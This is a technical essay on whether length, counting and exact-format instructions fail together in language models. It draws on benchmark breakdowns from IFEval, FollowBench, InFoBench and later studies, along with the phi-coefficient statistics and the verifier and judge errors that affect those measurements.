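# Do length, counting and exact-format instructions fail together in language models?

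## What the constraints are and what "failing together" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives, and people steer it with instructions in ordinary language. Readers can disagree about whether a response was "friendly but concise", but a short program can check whether it followed instructions such as "write exactly 100 words", "use the keyword three times" or "return only valid JSON" (a plain-text data format built from braces, quotation marks and commas). Models often miss these checkable instructions, and many people treat the misses as a single weakness caused by poor counting. Testing that explanation requires defining what the instructions demand and what it would mean for them to fail together.

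### One prompt with four kinds of constraint

A constraint is one requirement on a response that someone can check on its own. This prompt carries four:

> Write about the history of lighthouses in exactly 100 words. Use the word "keeper" exactly three times. Do not use the word "sea". End with the sentence "The light stays on." and write nothing after it.

A verifier is a program that checks from the text alone whether a response met a constraint. Each of the four verifiers for this prompt would take a few lines of code.

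| Constraint | Type | What the verifier does | A near miss that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 words | Length | Splits the text at spaces, counts the pieces, compares the total with 100 | 99 words |
| "keeper" three times | Counting | Finds every occurrence of the word, compares the tally with 3 | A fourth "keeper" |
| No "sea" | Lexical | Searches for the word, ignoring capitals | One "Sea" at the start of a sentence |
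| Fixed last sentence | Exact-format | Compares the final characters with the required sentence | The right sentence in bold type |

The types of constraint overlap. Meeting a word limit requires counting, so every length constraint is also a counting constraint, and "exactly five bullet points" is both a counting and an exact-format constraint. Benchmarks (standard test sets) also group constraints differently. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark IFEval, which has 25 kinds of checkable instruction and 541 prompts. IFEval puts keyword frequency under "keywords", with forbidden words, and the number of bullet points under "format", with JSON. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 36 kinds and classified the acrostic as lexical, although an acrostic on a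 five-letter word also fixes the number of sentences at five. An average over one of these categories therefore mixes constraints that require counting with constraints that don't.

Word-count constraints also differ in how strict they are. IFEval's constraints specify "at least", "around" or "at most" some number of words. One of its sample prompts sets a limit of 487 words for a question that a single line can answer, so a model can comply by being brief. Vasileva asks for exactly N words, with N between 40 and 60, which leaves only one acceptable total.

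To run a verifier, a researcher supplies the constraint's name and parameters. Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) used IFEval's verifiers to train a model in *AM-Thinking-v1*. Their sample input has a bullet-list check with the parameter 3 and a word-count check with the parameters 100 and "less than". The program returns true or false for each check. During training, a response earned a reward of 1 if every check returned true and 0 otherwise.

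The pass rate is the share of responses that meet a given constraint. The joint pass rate is the share of the same responses that meet all their constraints at once, so it can't be higher than the lowest individual pass rate. The number of constraints on a response is its load.

### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers can make the same mistake consistently. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with a set postscript. If a model writes the correct postscript in bold, a plain text comparison rejects it because of the asterisks that mark bold type. They therefore added a second, "loose" score, which checks eight versions of each response, covering every combination of keeping or removing the bold marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score accepts the email, but it also accepts some real failures, since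 deleting the first line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

For exact-format constraints, the pass rate can depend mostly on the verifier. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) required the complete visible output to be valid JSON with exactly the requested keys and no prose around it. The pooled pass rate for six models was between 13% and 21%, depending on how the prompt phrased the requirement. Nearly all the failures were outputs that a JSON parser could not read, and almost none had wrong keys. Vasileva also asks for JSON, as the solution to a logic puzzle, but the verifier there extracts the first complete JSON object from the response, so an introductory sentence does not cause a failure as it would under the first verifier.

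Vasileva checked all 55,962 failures recorded by an earlier set of 30 verifiers and found 5,733 of them, about 10%, doubtful. The largest group came from models that obeyed the constraint and then added a remark about it, for example an essay with no letter "j" followed by a note that mentions the letter "j".

Several verifiers split the text into sentences, and in the later, larger benchmark the splitting routine at first treated tables, bullet lists and JSON as prose. Among near misses on constraints about the order or length of sentences, between 33% and 59% of the failures were false. Vasileva fixed the routine before the final analysis; otherwise this scoring error would have made unrelated constraints fail in the same responses. Even when every verifier is correct, constraints can become linked through a shared output feature, which is a property of the text that several verifiers use,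 such as the number of sentences.

### Tokens and thinking mode

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. "The" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "lighthouse" may be one or several, depending on the model. To write a response, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the basic version of this process, it does not revise tokens it has already written. If it has written 97 words of a response that must be exactly 100, and the closing sentence needs four more, finishing that sentence will bring the total to 101.

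This loop doesn't keep a running total of words. Most models receive a signal of each token's position, but that signal counts tokens, not words or letters. The model has to work out any count it needs from the text so far, and do so again at each step. The section on tokenization and counting covers how much of the failure this explains.

Thinking mode is a setting in which a model writes a reasoning trace before its final answer. Developers train models to do this. Ji and colleagues, for instance, began with examples in a "think-then-answer" pattern and required the model-written replies among them to contain both parts. The model produces the trace's tokens in the same way as any others, so the trace doesn't give it a separate mechanism for counting. It does give the model space to write a draft, number its words, find 104 when the request was for 100, cut four and copy out the result.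 The verifier should see only the final answer, because stray reasoning in the scored text can break a word count and a fixed ending at once.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who reports that length, counting and exact-format constraints fail together could mean any of these:

- Low pass rates: models miss all of them often.
- Shared ranking: models that are poor at one are poor at the others.
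- Co-failure: two constraints fail in the same response more often than their separate failure rates predict.
- Common cause: one weakness produces the failures, or one remedy moves them all.

We can't tell from low pass rates whether constraints fail together. A model can meet each of two constraints 40% of the time with its failures either independent or concentrated in the same responses. Vasileva's results include something close to each of these cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of individual constraints, but only 12.4% of its responses met all of theirs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro met slightly fewer individual constraints, 42.1%, but 39.4% of its responses met all of theirs, because its failures were concentrated in the same responses. Vasileva attributes this to formatting. The prompt asked for the answer between a pair of tags, but Gemini used them in only 47% of responses, and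 without them the verifiers scored the whole output, including the reasoning. Constraints can also fail together when pass rates are high. Suppose a model meets a word count and a closing-sentence requirement 95% of the time each, and its few failures come from responses cut off at the output limit. Both constraints will then fail in the same responses.

Two constraints can rank models in the same order without tending to fail in the same responses. A large, well-trained model may beat a small one on both word counts and JSON, while within either model, the JSON is no more or less likely to be invalid when the word count is wrong. Inferring a pattern within groups from a pattern between them is known as the ecological fallacy. Constraints can also tend to fail together within each model but rank the models in opposite orders. This could happen if one model passes 80% of word counts and 60%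 of fixed endings, and another passes 60% and 80%. Models can share a ranking even when failures are rare, such as when all their pass rates are between 90% and 99%.

The distinction between co-failure and common cause matters most for the counting explanation, and neither implies the other. A model might estimate both the number of words written so far and the number of uses of "keeper", with separate errors. Imprecise counting would then lower both pass rates, but the misses would be independent. So finding little co-failure doesn't rule out imprecise counting as the cause of both. Conversely, Gemini's missing tags made constraints fail in the same responses without any counting error.

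A remedy that improves results on several constraints is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it may seem. Giving a model five attempts and keeping the best one tends to raise the pass rate on any constraint the model sometimes meets, whatever causes its failures. A remedy is evidence of a shared cause only if it acts on that cause and leaves others alone. Even if the constraints do share a cause, pass rates may not be low, because the effect may be mild, and models may not rank in the same order on each constraint, because the cause may affect every model equally.

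### Measuring co-failure with the phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two pass/fail outcomes. Write P(A) and P(B) for the two pass rates and P(A and B) for the joint pass rate. Then

phi = (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / sqrt(P(A)(1−P(A))P(B)(1−P(B)))

The numerator is the observed rate of passing both constraints minus the rate that independence predicts, and the denominator rescales this difference. Phi is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated, 1 when they always agree, and negative when responses that pass one constraint tend to fail the other. It treats passes and failures alike, so a positive phi means that more responses pass both constraints, and more fail both, than independence predicts.

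If two constraints each pass 60% of the time and are independent, both pass together 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. More generally, the joint pass rate is 0.36 + 0.24 × phi, where 0.24 is the denominator of phi (0.6 × 0.4).

| Phi | Both pass | Both fail | Exactly one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.067 | 38% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The second row sums to slightly over 100% because of rounding. The phi of 0.067 is the mean Vasileva measured across pairs of constraints. It changes the joint pass rate by less than two percentage points, while a phi of 0.5 changes it by twelve.

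Phi cannot reach 1 when two constraints have different pass rates. If 90% of responses avoid a forbidden word and 30% meet a word count, at most 30% can do both, and phi is only about 0.22 even when every response that meets the word count also avoids the word. A small phi between an easy constraint and a hard one is therefore partly due to the difference in their pass rates.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) uses a measure similar to the numerator of phi. For 231 pairs of instructions, it subtracts P(A)P(B) from the observed joint pass rate, and it reports a floor of −1.0 for pairs that no response could satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Within one set of responses, this difference can't fall below −0.25, so the floor of −1.0 implies that P(A) and P(B) come from responses in which the other instruction was absent. The measure therefore captures interference,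 which is how much adding one instruction reduces the success of the pair, rather than whether the two instructions fail together. Two contradictory word limits have the worst possible interference, but their phi is zero or negative because a response that breaks one limit may well obey the other. The study separates its 15 logically impossible pairs from those that a model could satisfy but doesn't.

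### Two ways to get a false correlation

Pooling strong and weak models is the easier mistake to make. Suppose a strong model passes each of two constraints 90% of the time, a weak model passes each 30% of the time, and the outcomes are independent within each model. The joint pass rates are then 81% and 9%. If equal numbers of responses from both models are pooled, each constraint passes 60% of the time, the joint pass rate is 45%, and phi is 0.375, although it is zero within each model. The pooled phi is positive because the strong model is better at both constraints, so a failure on one is evidence that the response came from the weak model, which makes a failure on the other more likely.

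Mixing light and heavy loads can also make failures correlate within a single model. In Vasileva's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro met 72.2% of constraints when a prompt had two and 14.4% when it had twelve. If two particular constraints followed those averages and failed independently at each load, a table with equal numbers of responses from both loads would have a phi of 0.34. A failure on one constraint makes it more likely that the prompt had twelve constraints, and therefore that the other constraint failed too.

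If two groups are the same size and both constraints have the same pass rate within each group, the false phi is the square of half the gap between the groups' pass rates, divided by P(1−P), where P is the pooled pass rate. Computing phi within each group before combining the results avoids this error. Vasileva computed it separately for each model, with the load held fixed, and then took the median across models. Using the median also keeps a few very weak models from dominating the result.

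Pooled averages mislead in the same way even when no one computes a phi. At a load of eight, the 15 models in Vasileva's study met 40.7% of individual constraints on average. Eight independent constraints at that rate would all be met less than 0.1% of the time, so the measured joint pass rate of 5.7% looks like strong clustering. But if we raise each model's own average to the eighth power and then take the mean, independence predicts about 1.5%, most of it from GPT-5.5, which met 80.2% of constraints at that load. Accounting for differences between models thus raises the prediction twentyfold without any link between constraints. The remaining gap could come from prompts that happened to draw easier constraints, from missing answer tags that make all eight fail at once, or from true co-failure.

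## What the breakdowns in IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench show

*Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo et al., 2024) lists IFEval, FollowBench and InFoBench among the most popular tests of instruction following, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses the first two. All three report scores by category, so they are an obvious place to look for failures that occur together. The original scores date from 2023 and early 2024, cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and are now out of date. The designs matter more because they determine whether the categories separate length, counting and exact-format constraints, and whether the prompts combine them often enough to reveal joint failure.

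### How each benchmark builds and scores its prompts

For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to vary the wording, then edited every prompt by hand. Programs score all the responses. The instruction-level score is the share of constraints met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts with every constraint met. Under strict scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level. Google's PaLM 2 S, a much smaller model, scored 55.8% and 43.1%. Loose scoring raised these four figures by two to four percentage points.

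*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds up each prompt in steps. One series starts with the question "Why can I see the moon during the day?" At level 1 the answer must be a table with two named columns, and at level 2 no explanation in the table may exceed 20 words. Each level up to level 5 adds one more constraint from the same category. The categories are content, situation, style, format, example, and mixed, which combines the other five. *FollowBench* reports the pass rate at every level as the "soft satisfaction rate" and the joint pass rate as the "hard satisfaction rate". Averaged over the six categories, the joint pass rate of GPT-4 fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 61.9% at level 5, and that of ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest of 13 models, fell from 60.9% to 21.4%.

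The third benchmark, *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), splits each instruction into yes/no questions. For example, one prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, such as "Is the summarization in the generated text composed of two sentences?" The score is an average pass rate, the share of all questions that get a yes. The six models tested scored between 78.4% (Vicuna-13B, a small open model) and 89.4% (GPT-4). Qin, Song and colleagues did not publish a joint pass rate.

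| | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 541 prompts | 820 instructions | 500 instructions, 2,250 questions |
| Constraints per prompt | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 4.5 on average |
| Categories | 25 types in nine groups | Five, plus mixed | Five, up to three per question |
| Scorer | Programs | Programs and GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Models in the original study | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Category scores | Bar chart | Tables by level | Radar plot |

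### Whether format belongs with length and counting

InFoBench has the most useful categories for this question because one of them, "number", covers both word counts ("a 500-word essay") and counts of items ("three arguments for renewable energy"). Qin and colleagues found that all six models scored highest on content and style, lower on format, and lowest on number and linguistic constraints. They found the same pattern when they repeated the scoring with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. But the radar plot has no printed values, so it shows only the order of the categories, and the labels make even that order harder to interpret.

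Most of InFoBench's "format" constraints don't require an exact format. They include "crafting a sonnet" and listing ideas as bullets, and Qin and colleagues also count a request for a critique, since a critique is a distinct kind of writing. A model can satisfy these with a recognizable attempt, whereas one stray character can make JSON invalid, so we can infer little about JSON from middling scores on sonnets and critiques.

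The number category has a different problem, which is that its score comes almost entirely from prompts with many questions. Qin and colleagues divided their instructions into an Easy Set, with an average of 2.7 questions per instruction, and a Hard Set, with 6.3. Only eight of the 419 questions labeled "number" are in the Easy Set, compared with 517 of the 1,395 labeled "content". Some of the number category's apparent difficulty could therefore be the difficulty of those prompts. I doubt this explains the whole gap, because number and linguistic constraints were also the weakest categories for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which scored higher on the Hard Set than on the Easy Set (87.9% against 82.9%).

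The linguistic category is broader than its name suggests. It covers "Victorian English" and technical jargon, but Qin and colleagues illustrate its difficulty with a request for a one-sentence plot of *Star Wars* in which every word starts with the last letter of the previous word, and the first letters together cover the whole alphabet. None of the six models met either condition. The task is much closer to a letter-frequency constraint than to Victorian English, because both conditions require control over individual letters and the second also requires tracking which letters are still missing.

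Format was one of the easiest categories in FollowBench, which seems to contradict InFoBench. The table gives the joint pass rate in each category, averaged over the five levels, for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Content | Situation | Style | Format | Example | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.8% | 76.0% | 92.7% | 88.7% | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 70.0% | 92.0% | 73.3% | 53.0% | 45.9% |
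| Qwen-Chat-72B | 67.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 43.2% | 57.3% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 58.7% | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 43.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% | 48.7% | 17.5% | 27.1% |

(GPT-4's 88.7% on format is the mean of its five published levels. The published average is 86.0%, which doesn't match them.)

Format ranked first or second among the six categories for all 13 models. But Jiang and colleagues included length constraints in the format category. When they used a language model to write new format constraints, their prompt listed seven kinds: length, hierarchical instructions, special output formats such as JSON or tables, required or forbidden word parts, several languages, literary devices, and grammatical structure. They report a single number for all of these, so a model could fail most of the word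 limits and still score well if it handled the tables and literary devices.

Keyword requirements are also hard to find. FollowBench classifies the inclusion or exclusion of a keyword as a content constraint, but its content category consists largely of extracting facts from documents and answering open questions. Keyword requirements appear mainly in the mixed category, which has only 17 instructions at each level and also includes sentence counts, writing styles and edits such as swapping the first and last words of a sentence. FollowBench therefore cannot isolate length or keyword frequency, and its good format scores are not evidence against the InFoBench result.

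IFEval has separate programs for checking word counts, keyword frequency, JSON and fixed endings, but Zhou and colleagues published category scores only for the nine instruction groups, as bars on a chart. At least 11 of the 25 instruction types require counting, and most of them are in groups that also include types that don't. They are spread over five groups: keywords, length, content, format and letter case (which includes the number of words in capitals).

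Where scores are reported by type, they vary widely across exact-format constraints. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested eight later models in several languages. Their average score was 67.5% for JSON and 91.3% for a fixed closing phrase, with word counts and keyword frequency in between. The original English benchmark has few prompts per type. Only 17 ask for JSON, so one response changes that score by about six percentage points.

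### Why IFEval can barely test co-failure

Since IFEval's programs score each constraint separately, it would seem possible to check directly whether a missed word count and invalid JSON tend to occur in the same response. The number of suitable prompts is the obstacle. Dussolle and colleagues counted 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. The first group tells us nothing about co-failure. A prompt with two constraints contains one pair and a prompt with three contains three pairs, which gives

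179 + 3 × 57 = 350 pairs.

The 25 types can form 300 pairs (25 × 24 / 2), so each pair occurs about 1.2 times on average, or slightly more often if we exclude impossible combinations, such as all capitals with all lowercase.

We can't compute a phi coefficient from one response, and small samples give imprecise estimates. When two outcomes are unrelated, the standard error of phi is about 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. To distinguish Vasileva's mean phi of 0.067 from zero at two standard errors, we would need about 900 responses for a single pair of instruction types, but IFEval has only one or two.

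Pooling types into groups helps, but it leaves too few prompts to measure whether length and format constraints fail together. Length types make up 143 of the benchmark's 834 constraints, and format types make up 157. If types combine at random, about 23 prompts contain both a length and a format constraint. The standard error of phi is then about 0.2, three times the effect we're looking for. Sampling many responses to each prompt would reduce the error, but a pair that occurs once would still have only one topic, one wording and one set of parameters. If both constraints failed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was their combination or something else in the prompt.

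The published averages do allow a cruder test. If every constraint has the same pass rate p and all failures are independent, the prompt-level score should be

(305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541.

For GPT-4, p is 0.836 and the formula predicts 413 fully satisfied prompts; the actual number was 416. For PaLM 2 S, p is 0.558 and the formula predicts 236; the actual number was 233. The prediction was too low for GPT-4 and too high for PaLM 2 S, and chance alone would easily produce gaps of three prompts.

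This rules out strong clustering across the whole benchmark. With an average phi of 0.5, GPT-4 would have satisfied roughly 22 more prompts than expected under independence, and PaLM 2 S roughly 34 more. A phi of 0.067 would add only three to five prompts, too few for this test to detect. The test also averages over all kinds of instruction pairs, so a strong link between word-count and JSON instructions, for example, could go undetected among hundreds of unrelated pairs.

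### An apparent case of co-failure on FollowBench

FollowBench prompts carry up to five constraints from the same category, and models meet all of them together more often than independence predicts. At level 5 of the format category, GPT-3.5 met 82.0% of individual constraints. If passing each constraint were independent of passing the others, it would have met all five in 37% of prompts, but it did so in 50.0%. LLaMA2-Chat-70B met all five in 36.7% of prompts, against a prediction of 17%. All 13 models exceeded their predicted rates, with an actual average of 39% against a predicted average of about 25%.

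Format constraints, including length limits, may tend to fail in the same response, but I think two other explanations for the result are likelier. One is that the prompts differ in difficulty. Each level of the format category has only 30 prompts, and some are surely harder than others. Suppose GPT-3.5 passes 95% of the constraints in half of them and 69% in the other half, with independent failures throughout. The average pass rate is still 82%, but the expected joint pass rate rises from 37% to about 46%. Pooling easy and hard prompts causes the same error as pooling light and heavy loads. All the models received the same 30 prompts, so uneven difficulty would produce the excess in every model.

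The other explanation is the scoring. GPT-4 judged most of these responses, and it gave its verdicts on all five constraints in a single reply after reading the whole series of prompts from level 1 upward. The overall quality of a response might therefore have raised its scores on every constraint at once. A program that checks each constraint separately avoids this problem, but its checks can still share an error, as with the sentence splitter in Vasileva's benchmark.

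Jiang and colleagues also tested whether failure at one level led to failure at the higher levels, which contain the same constraints and more. The failure carried over in 64.0% of cases for ChatGLM3-6B but only 42.2% for GPT-4. GPT-4 often failed with fewer constraints and then succeeded with more, which makes it hard to treat a failed prompt as simply beyond the model's ability. These results aren't evidence for or against co-failure, because they compare separate responses.

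### Whether a model can judge a count

The judge's reliability matters most for length, counting and exact-format constraints. If models are bad at counting, a model is a poor choice to check a count. Qin and colleagues still had good reasons to use GPT-4 as a judge. Three experts took 24 hours in total to assess the responses to 50 instructions and cost $1,416, while GPT-4 took an hour and cost $19.40. GPT-4's answers matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers.

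That 89% is an average over all kinds of question, and Qin and colleagues identify counting as one recurring cause of GPT-4's errors. One prompt asked for a random string of exactly 20 characters. The string in the response was described as having 20 characters but had 17. When asked whether it had 20, GPT-4 answered yes.

Qin and colleagues also published every verdict for one instruction. The task was to write a double strand of DNA, each strand 24 letters long, with equal numbers of A, T, C and G. In every block of six letters in the first strand, A and G had to outnumber C and T in the first half, and the reverse in the second. AGACTCGAGTCT, written twice, meets all these requirements, although they call them "somewhat contradictory". Four of the six questions used to judge each response require counting, so the responses from six models produce 24 verdicts on counts.

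| | Yes verdicts on counts | Disagreements with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 of 24 | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version (the benchmark's judge) | 12 of 24 | 12 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6 of 24 | 6 |

The benchmark's judge differed from the experts on half of the counts and gave twice their pass rate. On the two questions that Qin and colleagues classed as format, it differed on one verdict out of 12. The newer version of the judge got the right pass rate only because three wrong yeses canceled three wrong noes. Both versions marked the strands from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 as having unequal numbers of the four letters, although each strand has exactly six of each. This is only one instruction, and it doesn't establish a general error rate of 50%. Qin and colleagues chose it because models did badly on it, and it is surely harder to check than the number of paragraphs in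 an essay. Still, it shows that a judged score on number constraints partly reflects the judge's errors, and that the average can be correct when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

Wrong verdicts distort measurements of co-failure more than they distort averages. If a judge errs at random on 11% of verdicts, phi falls to about 0.6 of its true value, because the covariance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2 × 0.11)² ≈ 0.61. If the errors within a response tend to be in the same direction, as they might when one reply covers five constraints, phi rises instead. A judge's errors could therefore hide a real link between two constraints or create a false one.

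The evidence for FollowBench's judge, GPT-4, doesn't show how well it counts. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 88% of them, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (85%). But they compared judgments of whether a response met all of its constraints, across every category, so the 88% doesn't measure accuracy on counts specifically. The judge was also the same version of GPT-4 that scored highest in the results.

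Companies also withdraw the models used as judges, as OpenAI did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Yang and colleagues point out that scores based on that version are no longer comparable with new ones. When Qin and colleagues switched to the November version, all six models' scores fell by four to six percentage points, though their ranking stayed the same. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses a third judge, GPT-4o-mini, for FollowBench. A researcher can run IFEval's programs again and get the same results on the same text. The programs make mistakes too, but people can find and correct them, as Vasileva did.

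### Which senses of "failing together" the results support

The best evidence on low pass rates comes from InFoBench, where models scored lowest on number and linguistic constraints. For models of that period, this supports grouping counts with fine control over letters and wording. It doesn't support adding JSON or fixed endings to the group.

Shared ranking has the firmest support, although it isn't specific to the supposed family. FollowBench has enough models to compare how two categories order them. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the published averages of the 13 models, the correlation between format and each of the other categories is:

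| Category compared with format | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Situation | 0.91 |
| Content | 0.90 |
| Mixed | 0.88 |
| Style | 0.66 |
| Example | 0.27 |

Models that did well on format, including its length limits, also did well on content, where they mostly had to extract facts and answer questions. General ability is the more natural explanation, since weak counting can't account for this link. Models don't always rank the same way across categories, though. In the example category, prompts include worked examples in several clashing templates, and the model has to copy the right one. LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 0.5% in that category and 90.0% on style.

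There is less evidence from IFEval, but it is similar. *Eureka* (2024) scored nine models by IFEval category and found that Mistral Large 2407 outscored an older GPT-4 in every category. Model rankings are less stable across benchmarks. Among the six small chat models that Yang and colleagues started from, Llama-2-13B-Chat scored highest on IFEval (48.1%, compared with 43.6% for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat), but Qwen1.5-7B-Chat outscored it on FollowBench, 53.0% to 44.9%.

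IFEval rules out only a strong tendency for instructions to fail together, averaged over all pairs, and the excess of joint failures on FollowBench has simpler explanations. Neither benchmark can show whether length, counting and exact-format constraints in particular fail in the same response, and InFoBench's published scores don't measure this.

None of the three studies tested for a common cause, but Qin and colleagues suggest a different cause for each of their two weakest categories. They attribute failures on number constraints to poor numerical reasoning. They attribute failures on linguistic constraints to training, since models learn to continue ordinary text, which rarely contains sentences in which each word begins with the last letter of the previous one.

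## Results by constraint type in models of 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts. GPT-4 scored 76.9% in 2023. Unlike these overall scores, scores by constraint type show which constraints are still hard. If they cover enough models, they also show whether a model that is poor at one type tends to be poor at the others.

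### Which types are still hardest

*Eureka*, a Microsoft Research evaluation, found that by 2024 some models already came close to 100% in two of IFEval's nine categories: content (adding a postscript or placeholders) and the language of the response. Some models reached about 90% on format, punctuation, and fixed openings and endings, but even strong models met fewer than 80% of length and keyword constraints. Category scores could change by one to four points when the same model ran again, so small gaps between categories mean little.

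Dong and colleagues give pass rates for each of the 25 types in six models, most of them from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open models Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered the original and nine variants of every IFEval prompt. The table lists the six types with the lowest average pass rates, then a selection of the others.

| Constraint | Requires a count | Pass rate | Prompts passed in all ten versions |
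|---|---|---|---|
| Letter frequency | Yes | 74.2% | 49.5% |
| Number of words in capitals | Yes | 78.5% | 45.8% |
| Whole response in capitals | No | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Number of paragraphs, and first word of one of them | Yes | 82.5% | 51.4% |
| Number of sentences | Yes | 86.2% | 55.4% |
| Number of words | Yes | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Valid JSON | No | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| Keyword frequency | Yes | 93.1% | 68.0% |
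| Fixed closing phrase | No | 93.3% | 74.4% |
| Forbidden words | No | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Number of bullet points | Yes | 94.8% | 88.1% |
| Number of placeholders | Yes | 99.2% | 93.2% |

(Dong and colleagues label the pass rates "standard accuracy", which would mean the original prompts only. But Llama's 93.5% on 17 JSON prompts is possible only if the figure covers all ten versions.)

Five of the six hardest types require a count, so the old pattern still holds. But a count alone doesn't make a constraint hard. Models almost always include enough placeholders, probably because the prompts ask for "at least" some number and extra ones do no harm. The all-capitals constraint requires no counting and is still among the hardest. Like letter frequency, it depends on the spelling of words throughout the response.

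The most recent results by type come from *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026), which nests constraints inside one another. In one prompt, the model must write a riddle as a JSON object with the key "target_audience". The value of that key must contain another key, "Sources", whose value must be a list of exactly three different items, with the second in lowercase. The benchmark has 600 prompts, 150 at each depth from 0 (no nesting) to 3, and 35 types of constraint. A program looks for each part of the response in turn and checks only that part. If it can't find a part, everything inside it fails too.

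GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven models, met all the constraints in 86.7% of prompts at nesting depth 0 and 35.3% at depth 3. Five of the seven scored 6% or less at depth 3. Deeper prompts also have more constraints, so the decline combines the effects of nesting and the number of constraints. The next table gives each model's pass rates on the five constraint types with the most failures.

| Model | Characters | Words | Sentences | First word of a paragraph | Value from a fixed set |
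|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 37.0% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.8% | 48.6% | 68.6% | 40.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 24.1% | 47.8% | 66.9% | 30.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 32.3% | 46.7% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 80.0% |
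| All seven, pooled | 53.5% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 75.6% |

Mao and Chen describe the character, word and sentence constraints as exact counts, but they define them more loosely. The number of characters must fall within a range, while the word and sentence constraints can set a minimum, a maximum or an exact total. Four of the five types involve numbers, which again seems to support the view that counting is the main weakness.

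But these rates leave out most of the failures. The seven models met about 40% of all constraints on average, yet the lowest pooled pass rate for any type is 53.5%. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so the rates by type must exclude constraints whose part of the response the program never found. Counts were the hardest constraints among those the program could check. Missing or unreadable structures caused more failures overall, because every constraint inside such a structure fails. GPT-5.5 failed 34.7% of all constraints but passed between 82% and 98% of those the program could check in each of the five hardest types.

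### How much practice matters

Developers know IFEval's 25 types and can train models on them, so low scores on other types may partly reflect a lack of training. Mao and Chen suggest this is why character limits are harder than word limits, since IFEval checks word counts but not character counts. They did not test this explanation.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark IFBench to remove this advantage. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint in seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models then but are now well out of date, both scored below 50%. Small models were already scoring above 80% on IFEval at the time, so much of that success did not carry over to unfamiliar constraints.

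Pyatkin and colleagues published scores for four of the groups, and only for the small model Tülu 3 and two models they had trained on constraints of this kind. Tülu 3 scored 45.3% on count, 35.2% on format, 13.3% on sentence and 7.0% on words. Count was its best group, the reverse of what the usual explanation predicts. But the group's name is somewhat misleading, because it includes fairly easy requests, such as using at least a given number of pronouns, and several constraints in other groups also require counting. For example, one constraint in the "words" group allows only words whose length is a prime number.

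Many constraints in the "words" group apply to every word of the response, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A model that gets each word right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 100 words without an error only 37% of the time. This may also be why writing the whole response in capitals is so hard in IFEval. As with exact word counts, a single error is enough to fail these constraints, but the error need not involve counting.

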